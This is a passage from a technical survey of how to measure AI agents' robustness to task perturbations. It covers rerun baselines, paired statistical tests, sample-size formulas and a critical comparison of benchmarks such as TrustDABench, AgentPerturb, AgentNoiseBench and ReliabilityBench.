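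| Chance of solving each task | Clean score | Conditional failure rate | Loss per source question | Solves four variants out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all tasks | 80% | 20% | 16% | 41% |
| 1 on half, 0.6 on half | 80% | 15% | 12% | 56% |
| 1 on 80%, 0 on 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Only the agent that always gives the same result has a conditional failure rate of zero, so a tester can't work out the right baseline from the clean score. Rerunning the unchanged tasks provides that baseline. Among the tasks the agent solved the first time, the tester subtracts the failure rate in the rerun from the failure rate on the perturbed versions. For the first agent in the table, this gives 20% − 20% = 0.

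The rerun has to be separate from the run that selected the tasks. The agent solved all of the tasks in the selecting run by definition, so any later run will tend to look worse. Even if the tester keeps only tasks that an agent solved in three out of three runs, the first agent fails 20% of them on the next run, and the second fails about 7%.

The difference in accuracy doesn't have this bias, because tasks that change from fail to pass cancel those that change from pass to fail. Clamping the ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy at 1 brings the bias back. Suppose the clean score is 80% and two harmless perturbations happen to score 76% and 84%. The ratios, 0.95 and 1.05, average 1. Clamping lowers the second to 1, so the average falls to 0.975 and the perturbations seem slightly harmful. With 25 tasks and one run of each version, the first agent's average clamped ratio would be about 0.95.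 Clamping also hides real gains, since a perturbation that raises the score from 80% to 90% gets the same ratio as one that has no effect.

Worst-case measures, such as the worst result across 20 row orders, also need a baseline from repeated runs of the unchanged task. The first agent succeeds in all four runs 41% of the time, whether or not the task has been changed.

### Testing the difference task by task

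McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the tasks whose result changed. Let $b$ be the number that went from fail to pass and $c$ the number that went from pass to fail. If the perturbation has no effect, a change in either direction is equally likely, so a large imbalance is evidence of an effect. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a perturbation really does lower an agent's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.7 on each of 100 tasks. With one run of each version, the expected counts are 24 new failures and 14 new successes, which give $10^2/38 = 2.6$. A typical test would miss this 10-point drop.

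Comparing results on the same tasks also removes some of the noise that comes from the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates *prediction noise*, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two models that score about 50% has to reach about 11 points to be significant if the tester treats the two sets of results as unrelated. Pairing the results by question lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

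Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging over repeated runs helps a lot. In one comparison on 500 software repair tasks, between two models trained from the same starting point, data noise was about a sixth of prediction noise. Scores on original and perturbed tasks may be even more alike than those two models' scores, because the same agent attempts both versions, but Wang's results don't cover that case directly.

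Pairing isn't enough when one original task has several variants. A tester with 25 tasks and eight variants of each has 200 pairs, but an agent that can't do a task will tend to fail all eight of its variants. If results for variants of the same task have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the average is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of variants. With eight variants and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is about 2.1.

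The same problem affects ordinary benchmarks with groups of related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for these groups roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

A *bootstrap* handles this without a formula. A program draws 25 tasks at random from the original 25, with repeats allowed, and takes all the variants and runs of each task it draws. It calculates the drop, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It then runs its procedure on two samples from the same model, where any "drift" it detects must be a false alarm. A perturbation study can run the same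 check by treating a rerun of the original tasks as a perturbed version.

### How many tasks and how many runs

With 25 tasks, each task is worth 4 points, so a single run of each version can't show a 3-point drop. For the agent that solves each task with probability 0.8, a harmless change will produce about four new failures and four new successes. McNemar's $\chi^2$ is unreliable with so few changes, but an exact p-value is easy to calculate. If eight results change, seven new failures and one new success give a p-value of 0.07, so the drop is significant only if all eight are new failures, which is a drop of 32 points.

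Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks that a paired test needs. Here, $\delta$ is the drop that the tester wants to detect, $K$ is the number of runs of each version, and $\sigma_o^2$ and $\sigma_p^2$ are the average run-to-run variances on original and perturbed tasks. The last quantity, $\omega^2$, is how much the true drop varies from task to task:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_o^2/K+\sigma_p^2/K\big)}{\delta^2}.$$

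For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84.

Suppose the tester wants to detect a drop from 80% to 75%. The agent might lose 5 points on every task, or one task in 16 might become impossible while the rest stay the same. In the first case, $\omega^2$ is 0 and the two variances are $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ and $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$. With one run of each version, $n = 7.85 \times 0.3475 / 0.0025$, or about 1,091 tasks. The second case starts from the same number, but extra runs help less:

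| Runs of each version | Tasks needed if every task gets slightly harder | Tasks needed if one in 16 becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,091 | 1,091 |
| 5 | 219 | 313 |
| 10 | 110 | 216 |

When the harm falls on a few tasks, reruns cannot correct for a sample that happens to contain too few or too many of them. Even with unlimited runs, the tester would need about 118 tasks. A real perturbation probably resembles this case more than the other, since *A Jagged Frontier* traced about two thirds of its largest drop to three bugs.

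With only 25 tasks and one run of each version, the same formula gives a smallest reliably detectable drop of about 35 points. Ten runs of each version reduce this to about 11 points if every task is equally affected. A small set of tasks can therefore reveal a large effect, but it can't reliably detect a 3-point drop from a shuffle. Testing more operators also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 12 harmless operators, each tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%.

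A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that a change is harmless. To show that, a tester can use an *equivalence test*. The tester chooses the largest drop that would be too small to matter, say 2 points, and checks that the confidence interval for the drop lies within that limit. Equivalence tests usually need more data than a test for a drop. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes tests of this kind.

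Most models have a *temperature* setting that controls how random their choice of words is. At zero, they almost always pick the most probable word. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If a model answers a true/false question correctly 60% of the time, setting the temperature to zero can turn that into 100%, and 40% into 0%. The model then gives the same answer every time, but the tester is measuring different behaviour and can no longer find the true success rate by averaging.

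### Cosmetic changes to a computer desktop

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, compared runs in a perturbed environment with repeated runs in an unchanged one. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents do desktop computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. Each agent attempted every task three times on the standard desktop. The researchers compared these three runs with a second set, made up of the first standard run and one run on each of two altered desktops. The alterations covered wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone.

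Each set contains three runs, so an agent unaffected by the changes should do equally well in both. The last column shows the net change in the number of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs.

| Agent | Average success, standard | Average success, mixed | Solved 3 of 3, standard | Solved 3 of 3, mixed | Net change in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% | −20 |
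| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% | −10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% | −1 |

Only Claude's drop was significant. GPT-5's percentages imply a net loss closer to 14 tasks than 10 if they cover all 361 tasks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Claude solved 70.2% of the unchanged tasks on average but only 61.2% in every run, so without the repeated runs, a tester might have mistaken this variation for brittleness.

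The averages understate the effect because the two sets share a run, and only two of the three runs in the mixed set used an altered desktop. Claude's drop of 2.7 points therefore corresponds to about 4 points per altered run, and GPT-5's to just over 2. The results don't show that GPT-5 is more robust than Claude, because that would require a test of the difference between their drops. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that Kimi was already too inconsistent on the standard desktop for further changes to matter much. That may be right, but Kimi's average success rose slightly, so there is little sign of harm to explain.

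The paper describes all the changes as purely cosmetic, which is doubtful for the time zone. Moving the clock from Los Angeles to Tokyo often changes the date, which could alter the right answer to a task that mentions today or tomorrow. The experiment also changed several properties at once, so Claude's drop doesn't show which one mattered.

A further experiment used three smaller models at temperature zero, with software that keeps the calculations the same from run to run, to try to remove the randomness. The number of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 20 for OpenCUA and 19 for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell by 20 for a Qwen model. All three models still failed some tasks on one run that they solved on another.

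Clearer instructions helped the stronger agents more consistently. "Make Times New Roman the default font" could refer to one document or to all future ones, and an agent that interprets it differently from run to run will pass some runs and fail others. When the researchers rewrote such instructions to match what the grader checks, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved every time rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Fixing ambiguous tasks before perturbing them will therefore reduce run-to-run variation.

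### How much variation comes from wording

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, estimate how much of a model's inconsistency comes from the way a question is written. They applied changes such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases to well-known question sets, mostly multiple choice, and recorded whether a model answered each version correctly. They then split the variance of these results in two. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

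$$\text{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb E_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{wording}},$$

where $D$ is the question and $P$ is the version of it. The difficulty term is large when a model gets some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. The wording term is large when the same question is right in one version and wrong in another. A model's *brittleness score* is the wording term as a share of the total. It came to roughly half for most of the open models, and to more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

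However, the researchers ran each version only once, so the wording term also contains run-to-run variation. This can produce a high brittleness score even when wording has no effect. If an agent solves every task with probability 0.8 and is given many harmless variants of each, its score is 100%, because no task is harder than any other and all the variance goes into the wording term. If it instead solves half the tasks with probability 1 and half with probability 0.6, its score is 75%.

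Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and call the wording term an upper bound. They also derive a version with a third term, the average variance between runs of the same question in the same wording:

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb E_{P,R}[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb E_D\big[\text{Var}_P(\mathbb E_R[Y\mid D,P])\big]+\mathbb E_{D,P}\big[\text{Var}_R(Y\mid D,P)\big],$$

where $R$ is the run. For both imaginary agents, repeated runs would move all the variance out of the wording term and into this one. Romanou and colleagues assume that the third term is close to zero because the models' output was nearly deterministic. That is more plausible for Claude, which they ran at temperature zero, than for GPT-5, which requires a temperature of 1 according to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues.

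A brittleness score is also a share, so it doesn't give the size of a drop, which a separate worst-case measure reports. The most harmful of six word-level changes lowered Claude's average score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, while the average drops over all six were 3.2 and 5.5 points respectively. These drops are large enough that wording probably has a real effect, whatever the exact share. A single perturbation also changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, but this is harder to interpret because nobody measured how often a plain rerun would change the ranking.

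*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated runs and question variants in one measure. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They are grouped in families of four, each made up of an original and close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants.

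Most of that gap could arise even if the variants made no difference. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly will get four independent answers all right 88.5% of the time. The combined figure is useful to someone who needs an agent to be right every time, but it can't show whether a failure came from the variant or from an unlucky run. "Closely related" is also a looser standard than answer-preserving, so some variants may be harder.

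Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, which skews the sample toward harder questions. They also excluded tools and scaffolds, so the results describe models answering single questions.

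## How robustness suites are built and which changes break agents most

A robustness suite consists of a set of operators, the tasks they apply to and a rule for scoring the results. The main finding is often which operator lowers scores most, but a large drop is easy to produce. For example, deleting the revenue column from the sales table would make every agent fail, and a tester would learn nothing about the agents.

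### What makes a perturbation informative

A perturbation is more useful the more of these tests it passes:

1. It is valid, meaning that the changed task still meets its task contract.
2. Its effect is larger than run-to-run variation.
3. It separates agents. An operator that costs every agent 10 points doesn't help anyone choose between them.
4. It reveals failures that other operators miss. If two operators break the same 10 tasks out of 100, running the second adds nothing.
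5. It occurs in real use.

How often a change occurs can matter more than the size of the drop it causes. Suppose one change affects one file in a thousand and makes an agent fail on 30% of the files it affects, while another affects half of all files and makes the agent fail on 2% of them. Over a thousand files, the first causes about 0.3 failures and the second causes 10.

### Changes to data files

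The suite closest to the sales-table example is *TrustDABench*, which Shi and colleagues published in August 2026. They built it from two existing sets of data-analysis questions: AIDABench-QA, which mostly uses Excel workbooks, and DABench, which uses CSV files. The agents could run Python and command-line programs. Twelve operators alter the tasks without changing the answers, and they fall into four levels of difficulty. The numbers in brackets are counts of perturbed tasks.

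| Level | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|
| L0, basic | shuffle rows (102), shuffle columns (69), replace a header with a synonym (96), add a column with a similar name (49) | 316 |
| L1, values | write values in an equivalent form (84), convert units (15) | 99 |
| L2, structure | reshape a CSV between wide and long (175), split a CSV into linked tables (88), rearrange headers into several levels (97), move data across sheets (64) | 424 |
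| L3, interference | add decoy columns (232), add rows that are not observations (64) | 296 |

Three language models help build each item. Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a summary of the files and picks operators that suit the question. Kimi-K3 inspects the files, writes code to make the edit, and calculates the answer before and after it. The file comparison described earlier comes next, and then GPT-5.4 does the blind check. Finally, experts from a panel of ten vote on the item, which stays only if at least 90% of those voting judge it valid.

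Eight models attempted the tasks. The table gives their conditional failure rates.

| Model | AIDABench-QA | DABench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.76% | 6.44% | 9.10% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.27% | 9.85% | 10.56% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.78% | 7.56% | 11.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.90% | 7.18% | 12.04% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.42% | 9.93% | 13.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.01% | 9.44% | 13.23% |
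| Qwen3.6 27B | 21.43% | 12.16% | 16.79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 34.93% | 39.04% | 36.99% |

Shi and colleagues do not report rerunning the original tasks, so an unknown part of these rates comes from ordinary inconsistency between runs. The gaps between neighbouring models are also small. A rate near 10% over 500 attempts has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and more when several attempts share an original task.

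Differences between operators are harder to explain as noise. Shuffled rows, shuffled columns and header synonyms did little damage. Rows marked as non-observations did the most damage to every model, and moving data across sheets did the second most to seven of the eight models. Overall, L3 changes caused failures 2.82 times as often as L0 changes. Even if ordinary inconsistency caused every L0 failure, the same rate of inconsistency would explain only about a third of the L3 failures.

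That comparison assumes similar tasks, but each operator has its own set. All the L0 items come from AIDABench-QA, while more than half of the L3 items come from DABench, where seven of the eight models failed less often. This probably makes the L3 changes look milder than they are. It may also explain why L2 changes did slightly less damage than L1 changes, since a larger share of the L2 items come from DABench. The problem doesn't affect the leading operators, because nearly all the items with non-observation rows or relocated data use the same workbook benchmark as the shuffles and synonyms.

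A non-observation row is a subtotal, test entry or similar row, with a mark that identifies it. Suppose every sale in the sales table has an ID, and someone adds a fifth row with the ID TEST-1 and revenue of 90 for North. Total North revenue is still 180, but an agent that adds every North row gets 270.

The construction rules favour this operator. Shi and colleagues accept added rows only if counting them would change the result, and they apply a similar rule to decoy columns. They set no such requirement for row shuffles, and for many questions no plausible method would give a wrong answer after a shuffle. Part of the gap between the two operators may therefore come from how many of their items a careless agent could get wrong. Synonyms had to leave room for a plausible misreading and still did little damage, so their result is better evidence that these agents cope well with renamed headers.

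Added rows also change what a correct solution has to do, as the flawed values in *RADAR* did, so a failure doesn't show that the agent relied on something irrelevant. Adding rows is still realistic, because exported spreadsheets often contain subtotals and test entries. It is less useful for telling agents apart, since it was the most damaging change for all eight. Moving data across sheets may be more informative for someone choosing a model, because its effect varied much more between models.

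How models compare also depends on the measure. On AIDABench-QA, Qwen3-30B-A3B had twice GPT-5.5's conditional failure rate but a smaller loss per source question, 8.05 points against 9.23, because it solved far fewer of the original questions and so had fewer correct answers that could turn wrong.

*TrustDABench* also has seven operators that make a task unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary column or recording two values for the same fact. The correct response is to refuse or ask for clarification. A model judge gave full marks for this and half marks to an agent that noticed the problem but answered anyway. GPT-5.5 did best with an average of 24.21%, although it came sixth on the answer-preserving changes. Across all models, agents scored 16.49% when information was missing and 0.46% when it conflicted. Because these changes alter the right response, the failures don't count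 as brittleness. They are consistent with the results for added rows, where agents also often continued with a calculation that ran, without checking whether the data supported it.

### Missing, redundant and false inputs

*AgentPerturb* (Xu and colleagues, October 2026) alters the user's request, the written procedure, notes carried over from earlier conversation, and tool descriptions, but not data files. Each of these four inputs is tested with missing, redundant and incorrect material, which gives 12 families of perturbation.

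The suite uses 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers workflows across several applications. Ten models, all run in the same scaffold, attempted each original task once and one perturbed version of it from each family of changes. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon marks each run as a pass or a fail.

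| Model | APEX-Agents, original → perturbed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, original → perturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
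| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

The perturbations lowered scores by 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 points on Toolathlon, but the loss relative to the unperturbed score was larger on Toolathlon.

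The original scores are also fragile, because each rests on one run of 25 tasks. GLM-5.2 solved four of the original Toolathlon tasks. Had it solved three, its relative loss would have been 41% instead of 56%. Kimi-K3 looks the most robust on APEX-Agents, but it also had the lowest original score, well below that of the older Kimi-K2.6. If its original run went unusually badly, its loss would look too small. (GPT-5.6-Sol's 34% on Toolathlon can't come from one pass/fail run of each of 25 tasks, because every such score is a multiple of 4%.)

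Unlike a row shuffle, the missing versions remove information and the incorrect ones falsify it, even though the expected answer stays the same. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent has to decide whether a client's published profit guidance requires an additional 8-K, a US filing that reports significant events. The altered notes directed it to an internal policy document instead of earlier filings and precedents. The agent read a draft legal memo but never the final one, and gave the wrong answer, as a person who trusted the notes might well have done.

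The incorrect versions also mix very different edits. The instructions for generating them allow both a change to the letter case of a tool's name, which is similar to the header changes discussed earlier, and a false rule about whether counting starts at 0 or 1. The published scores combine these edits, so they don't show the effect of letter case alone. Redundant material comes closest to an answer-preserving change because it leaves every true statement in place.

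Xu and colleagues compared the families of changes on five models. On APEX-Agents, altering the procedures hurt agents more than altering any of the other three inputs, and redundant material hurt them more than missing or incorrect material. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request hurt agents much more than any other family of changes.

They also tested 67 edits to tool descriptions for Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a description with a false one lowered success by 21.1 points, while adding a nonexistent tool or removing a real one each lowered it by about 5 points. They attribute the larger drop to the lack of an error message, since nothing signals to the agent that the description is wrong. This fits the earlier evidence on errors, but the samples are tiny. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four successes in 19 pairs, and each of the other kinds of edit had a net loss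 of one.

Xu and colleagues correlated the losses from each pair of perturbation families, task by task, to see whether different perturbations reveal different failures. The average correlation was 0.45 for families that alter the same input, 0.37 for families of the same type, and 0.39 for families that share neither. They conclude that the altered input matters more than the type of alteration, though the difference is slight. The 0.39 is more informative because it means that even unrelated changes tend to break the same tasks. Run-to-run variation may explain some of this overlap. If an agent solves a task half the time and happened to succeed on the original, that task will look fragile under all 12 families.

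They then read the logs of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after solving the original. In 27, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. It briefly expressed doubt in two others and clearly stated a problem in one, but it never attributed the problem to a faulty instruction, note or tool. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into the final answer.

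The audit sampled only failed runs, so it can't show that agents rarely notice bad inputs. An agent that noticed the problem and recovered would have passed, and its log would not be in the sample. Only 10 of the 30 failures come from APEX-Agents, where the model's score fell from 88 to 47. Over 300 perturbed runs, that drop is equivalent to losing full marks on 123 runs, so the 10 audited failures can account for only a small part of it.

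For *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose types of noise from logs of real conversations between users and agents. User noise includes ambiguous, contradictory and rambling instructions. Tool noise includes failed calls, truncated results and false results. They applied both kinds to customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and VitaBench, and only tool noise to search questions. Scores for 24 models fell by an average of 20.8%.

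The source of the noise is realistic, but its strength does not represent ordinary use. Wang and colleagues generated the noise with a language model, using a prompt they had repeatedly revised to make a reference agent fail while requiring that the tasks stay solvable. This method is closer to an adversarial search than to a fixed operator. But they used the same final prompt for every model and averaged four runs of each task, which makes the comparison between models fairer.

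They conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. On τ²-bench, tool noise lowered the average score by about 22 points and user noise by about 7. On VitaBench, the drops were nearly equal, at about 10 and 8 points. The most harmful user noise was contradictory instructions, and the most harmful tool noise was a failed call. Ambiguous instructions did much less harm. Noise in the middle of a task usually did more damage than noise near the beginning or end.

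### Reworded requests and reformatted interfaces

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied the wording of a request separately from the format of an agent's tools. They tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and on airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the other 26. Each model attempted every original task five times.

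GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. The program applied the interface changes all together. On τ-bench, it changed field names such as `flight_number` to `flightNumber`, converted 14:00 to 2:00 PM, capitalized statuses and wrapped each response in an extra layer. It converted the agent's calls back before running them. On GAIA, it also changed letter case and dates in the question.

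Rabanser and colleagues report that most models handled the interface changes well but differed in how well they handled rewording. Rewording had the largest effect on GAIA, while most leading models lost little on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that the airline tasks allow only a few sensible sequences of tool calls, so a slight misreading does limited harm. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

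Princeton's online results, *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, give the ratio of perturbed to original accuracy for 13 agents, with a maximum of 1. For interface changes, nine agents score 1.00 and the other four score 0.93, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.72. For rewording, the scores range from 0.74 to 1.00. The averages are 0.95 for interface changes and 0.91 for rewording, which is a small difference to support the finding that only one of the two matters.

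The four low interface scores could still be due to chance. They correspond to agents solving 20, 11, 16 and 6 of the 26 tasks in a single perturbed run, roughly two or three fewer than usual. If a change had no effect, about half the agents should do at least as well as usual and score 1.00. Nine of the 13 agents scored 1.00 with interface changes, but only one did with rewording. This suggests that rewording has a small real effect even on τ-bench.

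The larger effect on GAIA is harder to trust because the rewordings had little quality control. The only filter described removes leftover formatting and versions shorter than ten characters. In one published example, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rewording names Paris, which removes a step. Other rewordings could make a task harder. GAIA grades by exact match, so an agent could fail because a rewording dropped an instruction about answer format.

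*ReliabilityBench* also tests rewording, in simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. Its lighter changes replace words with synonyms, reorder constraints and vary date formats. Its stronger ones add distractions, paraphrases and corrections partway through the request. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.88% on the original tasks to 88.12% with the stronger changes, and GPT-4o's rate with the stronger changes was almost the same.

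That is a fall from 155 to 141 successes in 160 runs, but the runs cover only 20 tasks. Each task was run eight times, with two agent designs, two fault settings and two repeats, so two tasks that became unclear could account for the whole drop. The evidence for the ranking of tool faults is even weaker. Agents succeeded least often under rate limits, which make a tool refuse calls for a while, but the difference was small, with 75 successes in 80 runs compared with 77 under a mixture of faults.

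*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* varies the text more, rewriting 19 science and mathematics problems in eight ways, including paraphrase, reordered facts, added explanation and a business setting. Seven models attempted them without tools. The most damaging version, which adds a contrast with an alternative scenario, lowered every model's average score by between 0.088 and 0.449. The researchers acknowledge that this version doesn't strictly preserve meaning and use it as a stress test.

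The scores measure how closely a solution's text matches the reference solution, not whether the answer is right, so a solution with one wrong number can score higher than a correct one that uses a different method. The researchers also ran each version only once, with a setting that makes answers vary. They conclude that smaller models can be more stable, which holds for the two Qwen3 models, but the smaller gpt-oss model was less stable than the larger one on all three summary measures.

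### The suites compared

| Suite | Source tasks | What changes | Who makes the edits | Validity check | Measure | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | questions about workbooks and CSV files | the data files | language model that writes code | file comparison, second model, expert votes | conditional failure rate | 1,135 answer-preserving items, 8 models |
| Xu and colleagues | professional work and tool workflows | request, procedure, notes, tool descriptions | language model | second model, benchmarks' own checks | relative loss | 50 tasks in 12 versions, 10 models |
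| Rabanser and colleagues | GAIA questions and airline service | wording, interface format, tool faults | GPT-4o for wording, programs for the rest | length filter for wording | ratio of scores, at most 1 | 191 tasks, 15 models |
| *ReliabilityBench* | scheduling, travel, support and shopping | wording, tool faults | rules and a language model | same final state required | success rate over two runs | 20 tasks, 2 models |
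| Wang and colleagues | customer service and search questions | user messages, tool results | language model with a prompt tuned to cause failures | solvability requirement | relative loss over four runs | samples from four benchmarks, 24 models |
| *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* | science and mathematics problems | wording, order of facts, framing | rules and a language model | manual check | similarity to a reference solution | 19 problems in 8 versions, 7 models |

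### Why the rankings disagree

The studies conflict most clearly on tools. Wang and colleagues found tool noise more harmful than user noise, while Rabanser and colleagues found that interface changes mattered less than wording. But the two studies altered tool output differently. If a tool reports North revenue of 120, an interface change might rename the field `northRevenue` and keep the 120, while tool noise might remove the 120 or replace it with another number. *ToolRobustBench* also showed that deleting fields did far more harm than rearranging them.

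Tool faults show how much a detail of the software can matter. Wang and colleagues found failed calls to be the worst kind of tool noise, but the models tested by Rabanser and colleagues handled faults almost perfectly. In the Princeton study, the program selects 20% of calls for a fault and then retries each of them up to three times by itself. According to the published code, the retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The share of calls that return a fault to the agent is therefore

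$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021.$$

An agent sees a fault in about one call in 50, so its high score is weak evidence of how well it recovers. The medium setting in *ReliabilityBench* affects 17.5% of calls.

Missing user information was by far the most damaging change on Toolathlon, but Wang and colleagues found that ambiguous instructions did limited harm on customer-service tasks. Either of two differences could explain this, though neither study tests them. Customer-service tasks already involve a conversation, so asking a question is a normal step, whereas an agent would usually complete Toolathlon's workflows alone, and Xu and colleagues added the requirement to ask. An agent could also correctly guess what a vague instruction means, but it can't guess a deleted file name or amount.

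*TrustDABench* found that shuffling rows did little harm, but *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* found that reordering the facts in a problem lowered DeepSeek-R1's average similarity score by 0.171. One likely reason for the difference, as with tables, is that the second test gave models only text to read and no code to run. Reordering sentences can also break references such as "this amount".

Model rankings also differ between suites. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable of seven models in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* and the least robust of eight in the test by Shi and colleagues. The first test favors solutions that keep resembling the reference, even if they are wrong, while the second counts correct answers from an agent with tools. GLM-5.2 came second in the data-file test but had the largest relative loss on Toolathlon. A robustness ranking from one suite is therefore a poor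 guide to robustness on another kind of work, as Xu and colleagues also found when they compared their own two benchmarks.

Despite these conflicts, changes that leave all the information in place and easy to find, such as shuffled rows and columns, clear synonyms and reformatted fields, tend to do the least damage. The largest drops mostly come from changes that remove or falsify information, or add material the agent has to recognise and exclude. Many of those drops partly reflect added difficulty. The main exception is rewording on GAIA, which is also one of the changes whose validity was checked least rigorously.

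### Testing the four kinds of change together

None of these six suites tests header case, row order, numeric noise and schema variation under one protocol. Shi and colleagues come closest, covering row order and several schema changes, but they don't test letter case or small numeric noise, and their 15 unit conversions are too few to give a useful failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues change the case of field names and values only together with other changes, and Xu and colleagues combine case changes in tool names with false information.

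Even within a suite, different changes are applied to different tasks. In *TrustDABench*, every row shuffle comes from AIDABench-QA, while 86 of the 88 items that split a CSV into linked tables come from DABench. A lower failure rate for shuffling could therefore be due to the change itself or to the questions it was applied to. To compare the four kinds of change directly, a tester would have to apply all of them to the same tasks, run each version several times and run the unchanged files just as many times.

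## What a drop reveals about how the agent solves tasks

Even after a tester has confirmed that a perturbed task is valid and that the drop exceeds run-to-run variation, the drop could have several causes. Only some of them mean that the agent relied on something irrelevant.

| Possible cause | Example with the sales table | What a further test should show |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised benchmark items | the agent recognises the published table and recalls 180 | a loss on public tasks but not on fresh ones of the same kind |
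| A shortcut tied to one feature | its code expects a column spelled "Region" | a loss only when that feature changes, on fresh tasks too |
| An unfamiliar format | it misreads headers written like "rEGION" | a loss that shrinks after an example in the new format |
| Extra difficulty | it now has to join two tables | people slow down or make more mistakes too |
| A fault in the scaffold or grader | it answers "180 dollars" and the grader accepts only "180" | a loss that vanishes when someone fixes the software |

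Several causes can act at once, so a test may remove only part of the drop.

### Faults in the grader

A grader fault is the easiest cause to rule out, because the tester can regrade stored answers without running the agent again. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of each benchmark's prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual scoring method compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. With that method, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the 12 prompts. When another model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. On a set of maths problems, a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as the model judge's.

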